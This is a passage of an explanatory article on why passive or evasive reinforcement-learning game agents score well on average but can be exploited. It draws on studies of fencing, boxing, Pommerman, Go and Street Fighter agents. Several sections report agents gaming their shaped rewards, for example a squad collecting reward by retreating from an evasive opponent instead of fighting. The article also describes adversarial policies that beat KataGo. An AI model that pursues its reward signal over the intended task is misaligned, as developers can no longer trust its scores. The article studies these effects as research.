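# Passive and evasive play in learned game agents: why it passes average tests and fails against adaptive opponents

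## Competitive games, fixed policies and two meanings of a strong player

A program that has learned a competitive game plays passively or evasively when it wins, draws or limits its losses mainly by not engaging its opponent, whether by keeping its distance, waiting, or staying at an edge or in a corner. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a bot for that fighting game that knocked out each of ten ranked human players more often than they knocked it out. One player found that crouching at the edge of the stage made the bot stop attacking, and the bot eventually fell off the other side.

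The bot did well against people who played normally but badly against a person who did something odd. Researchers have seen related failures in simulated boxers, wrestlers and other fighting-game agents. Some of these agents play passively themselves, and others fail when their opponent does. Explaining these failures requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

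### Policies, rewards and self-play

An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here a program that controls a fighter. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes (positions, speeds, damage so far) to what it does next. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that whatever led to more reward happens more often. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as an expected sum of rewards,

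$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that policy $\pi$ picks there, $R$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that might happen. In a fight, "everything that might happen" includes the opponent. A policy that maximises this sum is therefore the best one against the opponents that training happened to supply, and the formula gives no reason to expect much of it against anybody else.

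The simplest reward for a fight is +1 for winning and −1 for losing, given once at the end. It is hard to learn from because the agent receives only one reward for thousands of button presses. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that their algorithms could not learn to play well from it in *FightLadder*, a set of tests built on *Street Fighter* and similar games. They trained instead with a *shaped reward*, which adds reward for intermediate events, in their case damage dealt minus damage taken. Changing the weights on those two terms makes an agent more or less aggressive.

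Training also needs opponents. Many games come with computer-controlled ones, but these are predictable. Firoiu and colleagues trained agents that beat the built-in fighter at its hardest setting but would still not have challenged a low-level tournament player. The usual alternative is *self-play*, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *Competitive Self Play*, from OpenAI, describes simulated robots that learned to tackle, duck and feint through self-play, with a reward that eventually depended only on winning and losing. However, pairs of robots that trained together developed policies tailored to each other, which failed against new opponents. The developers responded by widening the *opponent pool*, the set from which an experimenter draws the opponent for each training or test match.

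The policy usually stays fixed after training. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) notes that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. A frozen policy may still act at random, but its probability of choosing each action in a given situation stays the same however often it loses there, while its opponents can change how they play.

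### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

A contest is a *zero-sum game* if one side gains exactly what the other loses. Wins and losses have this property, but shaped rewards may not, since two boxers who both earn points for closing the distance can both gain. So a policy can be better at collecting its training reward than at winning the contest.

The *best response* to a fixed policy is the strategy that does best against that policy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) builds on the fact that fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into a single-player one. The fixed player becomes part of the environment, so standard reinforcement learning can, in principle, find a best response.

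A *Nash equilibrium*, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock can do well against people who favor scissors, but loses every round to an opponent who notices and plays paper. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so the moves can't be ranked from best to worst. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls games with such cycles *non-transitive*.

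In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also secures the best result that a player can guarantee against the most damaging opponent possible. Game theorists call that result the value of the game, $v^*$. *Exploitability* is the amount by which a policy falls short of it:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\nu} v(\pi, \nu)$$

Here $v(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\nu$, and the minimum is reached when the opponent plays a best response. Since the game is zero-sum, the policy's shortfall equals the opponent's extra gain. An equilibrium policy has exploitability zero. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock has exploitability 1, the maximum possible.

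*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes an averaged version of this quantity exactly for finite games of hidden information. Its stated reason is that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit quirks in those opponents but can be exploited in the same way themselves. However, exact computation requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly $10^{170}$ decision points.

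For large games, researchers use an *exploiter*, a trained or human opponent that adapts to beat one frozen policy. The amount it wins is a lower bound on what a best response could win, and the bound can be loose. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against a poker policy that always calls, which is simple enough that the best response's exact winnings are known. A best response wins 2.33 big blinds per game (a big blind is a standard forced bet), and their exploiter won 1.61. So a heavy win shows that the policy has a real weakness, but a failure may only mean that the exploiter was poor.

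Published exploitability figures are easy to misread. Li and colleagues report the exploiter's raw win rate, so a sound policy in their evenly matched game would score 0.5 rather than zero. Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, even though it plays much better. They suggest also looking at how much training the exploiter needed.

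### Average strength and worst-case strength

In the everyday sense, a strong player beats most of the opponents it meets. If a share $q_j$ of the opponent pool plays in style $j$, and policy $\pi$ beats that style with probability $p(\pi,j)$, then the policy's average performance is $\sum_j q_j\,p(\pi,j)$. Win rates measure this average directly, and Elo ratings condense the same kind of match results into one number per player. In the stricter sense, a player is strong if no opponent beats it badly. The relevant measure is then $\min_j p(\pi,j)$, the win rate against a best response, which does not depend on the make-up of the pool.

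The two meanings of a strong player can be far apart. In an invented example, two policies for a fighting game, Hide and Engage, face opponents who either rush in or patiently trap the other fighter in a corner.

| Policy | Win rate against rushers | Win rate against trappers | Average, 10% trappers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 80% | 5% | 72.5% | 5% |
| Engage | 60% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

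Hide's average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 72.5, more than 13 points above Engage's. The test correctly measures which policy wins more often against this pool. If trappers make up a share $t$ of the pool, Hide averages $80 - 75t$ and Engage averages $60 - 10t$, and the two cross at $t = 20/65$, or about 31%. A developer whose test pools never contained more than 20% trappers would have no reason, from average win rates alone, to prefer Engage.

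Against Hide, trapping wins 95% of the time and rushing wins 20%. Against Engage, trapping wins 50% and rushing wins 40%. An opponent who is free to choose will therefore always trap. The equilibrium is Engage against trapping, with a value of 50%. Hide wins only 5% of the time against trapping, 45 points short of that value, while Engage matches it. The example favors Engage because it contains only two kinds of opponent. In a real game, a third style might beat Engage 90% of the time.

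Real systems show gaps at least this large. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes exploiters that beat it in more than 97% of games and were trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same exploiters lose to amateurs. They are *adversarial policies*, which win by provoking mistakes rather than by playing well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all three. The researchers had thought Go an unusually favourable setting for worst-case strength, because the programs are so good on average and an attacker can make only legal moves.

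Agents that are closely matched head to head can still differ in how exploitable they are. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that such agents in a digital card game were 28 points apart against an opponent that learned to exploit them. The exact size of that gap is unreliable because it comes from a single exploiter run per agent.

A fixed policy can sometimes beat an expert who is looking for its weaknesses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports a 20-game series of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, between the program Ataraxos and a player with 15 Dutch national titles. The player knew that the program would not adapt and had the whole series to look for weaknesses, but Ataraxos still won by a wide margin. A trained exploiter gets far more than twenty games against one person's skill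 to search for weaknesses, so a best response might still do well against Ataraxos.

### Passive agents, passive opponents and exploitable agents

In the invented example, Hide loses because it is passive. The real evidence is less tidy, because experiments that seem to show passive play failing have found several different things.

Sometimes the agent itself is passive or evasive. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, trained simulated humanoid boxers and measured their *engagement rate*, the share of a bout in which a boxer is within striking distance of its opponent and facing it. A boxer trained against one fixed opponent had an engagement rate of 0.495 and landed 23% of its attempted blows, while the best boxer in the study reached 0.824 and 69%. The comparison is direct evidence that the first boxer was passive. It also lost most of its bouts against the best boxer, but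 Yin and colleagues did not train an exploiter against either one, so the experiment doesn't show what an adaptive opponent would do. Parr, Dilipkumar and Liu (2017), in *Nintendo Super Smash Bros. Melee*, deliberately made an agent evasive by ending each match as soon as it took a hit. It dodged the hardest built-in fighter for a full minute 74.6% of the time, but it faced only built-in fighters.

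In other cases the opponent does very little and the agent breaks. The crouching player is one of these, even though the bot's refusal to attack also looks passive. Gleave and colleagues measured the effect more clearly in a game where a simulated runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes, while an adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. A lifeless blocker that exerted no force won less than 1%, so the adversary had to learn which way of lying on the ground would disrupt this runner. Because the runner was trying to run, the result exposes a gap in what it had learned and is not evidence about whether passive agents do badly.

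An agent can be exploitable for reasons other than passivity. Li and colleagues trained exploiters against the best *Street Fighter* agents from six training methods, and the exploiters' average win rates ranged from 0.88 to 1.00. The study did not measure how passive those agents were, so it is unclear whether passivity contributed to their losses. KataGo does not avoid fighting in any recognisable sense, yet it still loses to its exploiters. An agent can also be thoroughly passive and hard to exploit where keeping its distance is the right choice.

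Passivity and weakness need separate evidence, an engagement rate for the first and an exploiter's win rate for the second. To show that a passive policy wins on average and fails against adaptive opponents, an experimenter would need both measurements on the same frozen agent, and some sign that the exploiter wins by punishing the passivity. Few studies measure more than one of these things, so anyone making the general claim has to combine experiments on different agents in different games.

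## How training teaches an agent not to engage

An agent can learn to avoid its opponent without ever being rewarded for it, if it finds while still unskilled that attacking goes worse than doing nothing. The Fencing Game is a good first example because its rules are simple enough to use in calculations. *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (Yang, Habibi and colleagues, 2022) presents the game as a way for people to exercise against a robot. An attacker and a defender, each holding a sword, stand on either side of a small spherical target area. The attacker tries to get its sword into this area, and the defender tries to stop it.

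### Why a beginner does better by waiting

*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated version with two robots and ten-second games. In this zero-sum game, the attacker scores 1 point for every hundredth of a second that its sword spends in the target area untouched, and loses 10 points if the defender's sword touches it there.

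A third rule discourages the defender from waiting with its sword in the target area, which could make it very hard to beat. The attacker receives 10 points if the defender's sword stays there for more than two seconds. No rule penalises an attacker for holding back, so an attacker that never attacks finishes on 0, or above 0 if the defender breaks the two-second rule.

Suppose that a successful attack keeps the sword on target for a fifth of a second, which is worth 20 points, and that a blocked attack costs a single penalty of 10. The 20 points and the success rates below are assumptions for the sake of the example. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, its expected score is

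$$20p - 10(1-p) = 30p - 10.$$

An agent whose attacks succeed 20% of the time loses an average of 4 points per attack, so it does better by waiting, which scores 0. At a 50% success rate, it would gain an average of 5 points per attack, and waiting would be a mistake. The two options break even at a success rate of one in three. The agent can only get from 20% to 50% by practising, but at first it loses points on average when it attacks. A training procedure that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent will therefore reduce attacks before the agent has become good at them.

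The break-even point also depends on how long a hit lasts. If a beginner's hits last only a twentieth of a second, each is worth 5 points, and the beginner must succeed in two of every three attempts to break even. An expert whose hits last half a second needs to succeed in only one of every six. So an unskilled attacker probably needs a higher success rate to break even, even though it lands fewer hits.

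Early punishment can be much harsher than this. Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in Pommerman, a research version of the console game *Bomberman* in which four agents move around a small board and the last one alive wins. An agent can attack only by placing a bomb, which explodes ten time steps later and kills anyone in the blast, including the agent that placed it. Gao and colleagues calculated that an agent moving at random after placing a bomb would kill itself about 40% of the time from a typical starting position, and 16% of the time even on an empty board, the easiest case.

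An agent may need to survive eight of its own bombs to clear a path to its opponents. With a 40% chance of dying from each bomb, its chance of surviving all eight is $0.6^8$, or less than 2%. Even if it does, it gets the reward for winning only once all its opponents are dead.

Gao and colleagues trained agents against opponents that never moved. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm won none of the roughly 400,000 games it played over five days of training. When they added a module that removed any move leading to certain death, the same algorithm learned the task. The opponents did nothing in either case, so their skill can't explain the failure.

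That experiment counted wins, not bombs placed, so by itself it doesn't show that the agents became passive. However, *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents in this game commonly learn not to place bombs at all. The likely reason, reported in *Pommerman* (2018), is that placing a bomb is highly correlated with losing, even though an agent has to use bombs well to win.

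Pommerman also sometimes rewards hiding, because opponents often blow themselves up and the survivor gets the reward for winning even if it did nothing. *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (Singh, Dhull and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent from a student project that learned to look for a corner and wait for the others to eliminate themselves. The agent lost all five of its reported games against the game's standard scripted players. Five games are too few to establish much, but they illustrate the risk of relying on opponents' mistakes.

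### How the agent stops finding out

Reinforcement learning gets its information from what the agent does, so an agent that rarely attacks produces very little information about attacking. An agent that avoids attacking early in training could in principle try again later, when it moves better or the defender has become worse, but it may attack too rarely to learn that its chances have improved.

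A simplified fencer makes this precise. At each opportunity it attacks with probability $q$ and otherwise waits, so its expected reward is $J = q(30p - 10)$. Many algorithms improve a policy by adjusting its parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. If a single parameter $\theta$ controls the attack probability through the usual S-shaped curve, $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the adjustment is proportional to

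$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)(30p-10).$$

At the start, the fencer attacks half the time and succeeds 20% of the time. The expression equals 0.25 × (−4) = −1, which pushes the fencer away from attacking. Suppose the fencer now attacks only 1% of the time and its success rate rises to 50%, perhaps because the defender has got worse. Attacking is now better than waiting, but the expression equals only 0.0099 × 5, or about 0.05, so the push back towards attacking is a twentieth as strong as the original push away. The algorithm also has to estimate this push from a handful of attacks, so the noise may well be larger than the push itself. And a fencer that attacks 1% of the time gets a fiftieth of the practice of one that attacks half the time, so its success rate is unlikely to rise to 50% at all.

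Avoidance can also come from a statistical bias that psychologists call the hot stove effect. People and other learners return to options that went well and avoid options that went badly, so they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if the learner only tries the bad option less often. In the paper's example, an option's payoff has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average result is positive and only once more otherwise. Later trials therefore dilute an unlucky start much less than a lucky one. The final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative one.

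The bias grows as results vary more, and the results of attacking vary much more than those of waiting. If a fencing attack succeeds one time in three, so that its true value is 0, the same rule of two trials followed by ten or one would give an average estimate of −2.2 points. A learner that compared this estimate with the known value of 0 for waiting would wait, even though the two are equally good.

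Denrell's result is about learning in general, and he notes that the bias disappears in the long run as samples accumulate. A game agent that kept trying a few attacks would eventually learn what its attacks are worth, but it could still settle on passive play. Denrell's option has a fixed value, whereas an attack becomes more valuable as the attacker improves. An agent could correctly estimate that its current attacks lose points, and so keep waiting, even though practice would have earned those points back many times over.

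### How the opponent stops learning too

Self-play works only as long as each agent gives the other new challenges, and in the Fencing Game this can stop happening. The defender can gain points only by touching the attacker's sword in the target area. If the attacker stays away, skilled and unskilled defenders both score 0, so training can't select for skill. The defender can then learn only from the two-second rule, which leads it to keep its sword out of the target area.

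Yang and colleagues describe the attacker as leading the learning process because, if it stops attacking to avoid penalties, both agents can get stuck exploring very poor strategies. The defender may get worse at blocking. Attacks would then become worthwhile, but the attacker would be slow to learn this because it hardly ever tries one.

Researchers who evolve two competing populations of programs met a related problem earlier. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes how, when one population becomes so dominant that the other cannot score against it, the pressure to improve disappears and both stop getting better. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) calls this condition, in which random drift takes over from selection, *detachment*. The fencers can reach a similar standstill without one side becoming so dominant, because the attacker only has to be below its break-even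 rate while it is learning whether attacks are worthwhile.

*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* also describes populations that cycle through the same few strategies, which can look like competition even though no agent improves. For their fencing robot, Yang, Habibi and colleagues first trained each agent against its opponent's latest version, with extra reward to encourage exploration. They expected that continuing this way would probably trap both agents in a poor equilibrium or leave them cycling through strategies, so they switched to rewarding only the game score and drew opponents at random from earlier versions.

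### Seventy fencing attackers

The argument so far is mostly arithmetic. The best evidence that training produces cautious fencers comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained 70 attackers and counted how often they attacked. They were mainly studying a new training method that gives one of the two agents an advantage while both are learning.

Write $J$ for the attacker's expected score, $\theta_1$ for the parameters of the attacker's policy and $\theta_2$ for those of the defender's. In ordinary training, both agents adjust their parameters at the same time:

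$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha_1 \nabla_{\theta_1} J, \qquad \theta_2 \leftarrow \theta_2 - \alpha_2 \nabla_{\theta_2} J.$$

The attacker changes its policy in the direction that raises the score, and the defender in the direction that lowers it, with step sizes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Each agent's step is calculated as if the other's policy were fixed, although that policy is about to change too.

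The new method borrows from the *Stackelberg game*, a model in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays a best response to it. The follower learns as before. The leader's update adds a correction for how the follower will respond. With the attacker as leader, the gradient in its update becomes

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}J \;-\; \nabla_{\theta_1\theta_2}J\,\left(\nabla^2_{\theta_2}J + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\nabla_{\theta_2}J.$$

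The last factor, $\nabla_{\theta_2}J$, measures how much the score changes when the follower's policy changes. The factors before it estimate how the follower's best response would shift if the leader changed its own policy. The number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix inverse stable and also controls the size of the leader's advantage. The correction has its full strength when $\lambda$ is close to 0 and vanishes when $\lambda$ is very large, which leaves ordinary training.

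In a toy example, the leader's policy is a single number $x$, the follower's is a single number $y$, and the leader's score is $J = xy + y^2/2$. At $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the leader's ordinary gradient is $y$, which is 0, so the leader stays where it is. But the follower's best response to $x = 1$ is $y = -1$, which would lower the score to −0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the leader's corrected gradient is $0 - 1 \times 1 \times 1 = -1$, so the leader starts moving towards $x = 0$, where the follower can't push its score below 0. The correction anticipates how the opponent's policy will change during training, not the opponent's next move within a bout.

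Yang and colleagues first checked that leading is an advantage. They used a simpler game in which two carts, joined by a spring, each balance a pole and try to topple the other's. Under ordinary training, player 1 scored about 50 on average, and its worst loss was by 877 points. When trained as leader, it averaged 135 and never lost by more than 87. When they cut player 1's maximum force to 30% of its opponent's, it was much weaker than its opponent under ordinary training but roughly equal when trained as leader.

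The Fencing Game experiment compared seven training settings: ordinary training, three with the attacker as leader and $\lambda$ set to 50, 500 or 1,000, and three with the defender as leader and the same values. Each setting was run with ten random seeds, giving 70 attackers. Each attacker then played 100 games against a defender that none of them had met in training. This defender followed a hand-written rule that placed its sword between the target area and the nearest point of the attacker's sword, with some randomness added. The rule can dominate any attacker that moves no faster than the defender, and the two robots had identical physical abilities.

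In all seven settings, a large portion of the attackers settled on conservative strategies, making few attacks and averaging scores slightly above or below zero. Yang and colleagues were not surprised, because starting an attack carries a large risk of a penalty. Giving the attacker more of an advantage during training made only a small portion of the agents increasingly aggressive, and those agents landed more attacks.

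The advantage did matter among the highest-scoring attackers. None of the top five had trained against a defender that was the leader, and the best two had been leaders themselves, with $\lambda$ at 500 and 50. Both had learned to lure the defender into a position where its arm joints had little freedom of movement, and then attack while it struggled to get out. This suggests that the cautious majority had missed something, because much better attacking was possible with the same body, rules and defender.

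But attacking more often was not enough. Some of the most aggressive attackers did badly, including one trained as leader with $\lambda$ at 500, the same setting that produced the best attacker. Against a defender this good, a poor attacker may lose less by holding back. The cautious policies were therefore reasonable given the agents' skills, and the problem was that the agents hadn't learned better ones.

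All 70 attackers started from the same pair of pre-trained policies, so some of their shared caution may have come from that common start. A more important limitation for the question of exploitability is that Yang and colleagues did not train exploiters against the cautious attackers. Every attacker faced the same rule-based defender, which did not adapt. The experiment shows that training often produces caution, but not how a cautious attacker would do against an opponent trained to exploit it.

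Under the Fencing Game's scoring rules, an attacker that never puts its sword into the target area cannot lose a point, whatever the defender does. By never attacking, it gives up only the value of the game, so its exploitability equals that value. An adaptive defender could take points from a cautious attacker only through the few attacks the attacker still makes. A passive boxer can still lose points because its opponent can walk over and hit it. The Fencing Game is therefore good evidence about how avoidance arises, but passive agents are unlikely to lose heavily in it.

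Self-play can also make an agent too aggressive. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses an earlier agent for *Generals.io*, an online strategy game. That agent's developers reported that self-play without shaped reward produced an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and their agent trained with shaped reward beat the one trained without it in 71.9% of games. The paper's newer agent reached superhuman strength with a reward based only on winning and losing. Whether an agent becomes too cautious or too aggressive seems to depend on the game and the amount of training as well as on the reward.

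### When the reward makes waiting acceptable

The cautious fencers had missed a better way to play. In other cases the agent has learned exactly what its reward encourages, which is to keep away from its opponent.

Damage penalties are the simplest case. Under a reward of damage dealt minus damage taken, like the one Li and colleagues used for *Street Fighter*, an agent that stays out of reach scores 0. A beginner that deals 10 points of damage per exchange and takes 30 scores −20. If the designer doubles the weight on damage taken, an agent has to deal twice as much damage as it takes just to score 0. A time limit helps the agent that stays out of reach, because the match ends even if nobody fights.

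Draws can also teach an agent not to engage. *CompetEvo* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated ants, bugs and spiders whose bodies evolved along with their tactics. In one contest, modelled on sumo wrestling, each animal tried to knock the other over or push it out of the ring. The winner received 2,000 points and the loser −2,000. If a draw were worth 0, an animal with a win probability of $p$ would gain from fighting, on average, only if $2000p - 2000(1-p) > 0$, or $p > 1/2$. An animal more likely to lose than win would therefore score better by stalling for a draw.

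Huang and colleagues instead took 1,000 points from both sides after a draw. That lowers the threshold to 25%, so even a fairly weak animal has a reason to fight. They explain that the agents might not learn aggressive behaviour without the penalty, but they did not measure this. The penalty also makes the training reward no longer zero-sum.

A rule about when the match ends can matter as much as the points. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, trained agents in a walled room with healing items and a safe zone that gradually shrinks to nothing. Agents carry a short-range weapon and lose health whenever they are outside the zone. He compared three levels of what he called competitiveness:

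| Level | Each step alive | Each step dead | Kill | Own death | Episode ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all agents are dead |
| Medium | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | one agent is left |
| High | +1 | −1 | +100 | −100 | one agent is left |

With two agents in the room, they almost always attacked when they came within range under the low setting, even though it gave them no reason to fight. The medium setting was meant to be more competitive but made them peaceful. In one version, the agents swung their weapons constantly when nobody was near and almost stopped when an opponent came into range. Kills nearly vanished by the end of training.

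The rule for ending the episode explains this odd result. In the low setting, an agent that kills its opponent keeps collecting a point per step, but in the medium setting the kill ends the episode and the winner collects no more points. Both agents in the medium setting therefore score higher if both stay alive, so not fighting is the right policy under the reward that Fanti set.

Even a reward of 100 points for a kill did not produce much fighting. Fanti's explanation is that surviving longer may earn more than the kill does. The training algorithm supports this, though by a narrower margin than it might seem, because it discounted future reward by 1% per step. An endless supply of single points is therefore worth only $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points today. For an agent that expects to live for a long time, a certain kill gains about as many points as it gives up. A fight with a 90% chance of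 victory is worth only 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points. Any appreciable risk of dying therefore makes fighting worse than surviving until late in the episode, when there is little survival reward left to lose. In practice, some episodes ended in an early kill, while in others the agents ignored each other and earned high rewards.

When Fanti put four agents into two teams, they kept attacking anyone in range but tended to spread out into different corners of the room, sometimes leaving the safe zone to get there. He suggests they had learned that standing near other agents is dangerous. A weapon does far more damage than being outside the zone, so this could make sense in the short term, but agents often died early as a result. These descriptions are based mainly on watching the trained agents play, so they are less reliable than the kill counts.

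Agents may also avoid fighting because another activity earns them more reward. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes simulated animals that earned reward by fetching bricks and could also attack each other. At first, the loser of a fight dropped its brick and could not act for a while, but the winner gained nothing directly. Most of the animals got more reward from carrying bricks than from risking a fight, and combat was rare until the experimenter added a direct reward for winning.

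### Reward for retreating

The clearest case of reward for not fighting comes from *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026). In that work, a squad of five agents learned to fight a single scripted opponent. At the start of each training episode, the program gave the squad one of four instructions: surround, attack, flank or retreat. Each instruction had its own shaped reward to teach the squad what it meant. In the finished game, a language model would choose among the four during play.

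The basic reward encouraged the agents to close in. At every step, an agent received $0.01\,(1 - d/d_{\max})$, where $d$ is its distance from the opponent and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance in the arena, plus 0.001 for staying alive. Under the retreat instruction, a second term increased with distance, and at its original size it could completely cancel the incentive to close in. If, for instance, the retreat term is $0.01\,d/d_{\max}$, the two distance terms add up to 0.01 at every distance. An agent at the far wall then receives as much per step as one in the middle of a fight, without risking the penalty for dying.

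One scripted opponent was evasive. It moved away from the nearest agent and struck only when an agent came close. When the squad had the retreat instruction and met this opponent, both sides backed away, and the squad collected shaped reward without combat. The training reward collapsed at about 1.6 million steps, while the squad was facing only the evasive opponent.

Nair and Karim halved several of the shaping terms, including the one for retreating. They also stopped giving the retreat instruction against the evasive opponent and another that sometimes retreated. Training then ran to its full 3 million steps without another collapse, and the finished squad beat the evasive opponent in 93% of games. Because they made both changes together, we cannot tell which was necessary. A badly balanced reward and an opponent that also kept its distance were enough to cause the earlier collapse. It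 did not require two learning agents to discourage each other, since the opponent was a script that could not learn.

### The spider that jumped

Huang and colleagues also saw avoidance in their other contest, in which two animals start face to face and the first to reach the line behind its opponent wins. They intended the animals to collide, block and shove, but without preparatory training, a spider could learn to avoid the confrontation by jumping over its opponent.

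They dealt with this by adding a warm-up of about 100 rounds of training before the contest began. During the warm-up, the animals earned reward for moving quickly in the right direction without wasting energy, and the training guided them to stay as close to the ground as possible. The main training then moved gradually from this kind of reward to reward for winning:

$$R = \kappa R_d + (1-\kappa)R_s, \qquad \kappa = \max\left(\frac{T-t}{T},\,0\right).$$

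$R_d$ is the reward for basic skills, $R_s$ is the reward for the result, $t$ is the current round of training and $T$ is the round at which the reward for basic skills falls to zero. At the start the weight $\kappa$ is 1 and only the basic skills count. Halfway to $T$ the two rewards have equal weight, and from $T$ onwards only the result matters. By the time an animal's reward depended on beating its opponent, it could already walk up to it and make contact.

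The spider may not have been doing anything wrong, since the aim of the contest was to reach the line and jumping over an opponent is a good way to get there. Huang and colleagues objected because ordinary animals in their simulation could not do the same, and because such tricks tended to make the two sides' strategies diverge too early. They did not report how often the jumping spider won, or whether an opponent could have learned to catch it.

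## Passive boxers and how avoidance is measured

Boxing is a better place than the Fencing Game to look for passive agents that lose, because keeping away does not protect a boxer from being hit. But researchers first need a way to tell which boxers are passive.

### How simulated boxing works

A simulated boxer is a humanoid body in a physics simulator, and its policy has to control every joint and keep the body upright. Learning to balance and fight at the same time is very hard, so developers usually teach the movements first. *Control Strategies for Physically Simulated Characters Performing Two-player Competitive Sports* (Won, Gopinath and Hodgins, 2021) is an early example. Its boxers and fencers learned basic skills from recordings of people, then learned strategy by competing.

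Yin and colleagues followed a similar order with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. They recorded professional boxers and trained a controller to copy about half an hour of movement, including mirrored versions. They then compressed these skills into a code of 32 numbers. The boxer's policy outputs a code 50 times a second, and a separate decoder network turns it into joint movements. The policy first trained against an opponent that stood still, then moved on to self-play.

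The scoring rule affects how much a boxer loses by keeping away. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a boxing game in which each boxer tries to do more damage to the opponent's head and torso than it receives. Two boxers who never meet do no damage, so neither gains an advantage. In Yin and colleagues' game, a boxer loses as soon as any part of it other than its feet touches the ground, so a boxer can win without throwing a punch if its opponent falls over.

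An agent that skipped the warm-up hardly learned to box, though its win rate alone would suggest otherwise. In tests it spent only 12% of the time in position to strike, and 5% of its attempted blows landed. It still won 94% of its bouts against an agent that controlled its joints directly, without the decoder, although that opponent did better on both measures. The opponent's serious trouble staying upright probably explains many of these wins. Yin and colleagues gave it 0.418 on a scale where 1 is perfectly upright, against 0.942 for their best boxer.

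### What damage figures show

The amount of damage each fighter takes is more informative than who won, but it still leaves avoidance hard to identify. Younes, Kijak and colleagues (2023), in *MAAIP*, simulated boxing and Qwankido, a Sino-Vietnamese martial art. Their agents earned reward for moving and reacting like recorded human fighters, and none for winning. In one experiment, half of the reward depended on avoiding blows:

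$$r = e^{-w f}$$

Here $f$ is the force with which the opponent strikes the fighter's head, torso and pelvis, and $w$ controls how quickly the reward falls as that force rises. A fighter that takes no hits to these areas receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whether it blocks skilfully or stands out of reach.

With this reward, the combined damage to both fighters fell by 69% for one pair of boxers, 25% for another and 95% for the Qwankido pair. Younes and colleagues describe the resulting Qwankido fight as more defensive and less engaging, and they also saw more blocking. Better blocking and fewer attacks would both lower the damage, so the damage figures don't show how much each contributed. Both fighters trained with the same reward, so each also faced an opponent with reason to be cautious.

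Rewarding damage dealt instead raised the combined damage to between 2.4 and 5.7 times its original level. The original level was low, partly because the agents copied human fighters whom Younes and colleagues had asked to pull their punches for safety. An agent that learns from recordings can therefore learn restraint that has nothing to do with winning.

### Engagement rate and landing rate

Yin and colleagues measured avoidance more directly. They introduced the engagement rate to penalise what they call tactical avoidance, and for a bout of $T$ steps they define it as

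$$\text{engagement rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[\,0.5 \le d_t \le 1.2 \ \text{ and } \ \cos\theta_t > 0.9\,\right].$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the boxers in metres, and $\theta_t$ is the angle between the direction the boxer faces and the direction to its opponent. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A cosine above 0.9 means the boxer faces within about 26 degrees of its opponent.

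The *landing rate* is the proportion of attempted blows that make contact with more than 10 newtons of force. This threshold is low for a punch, at roughly the weight of one kilogram.

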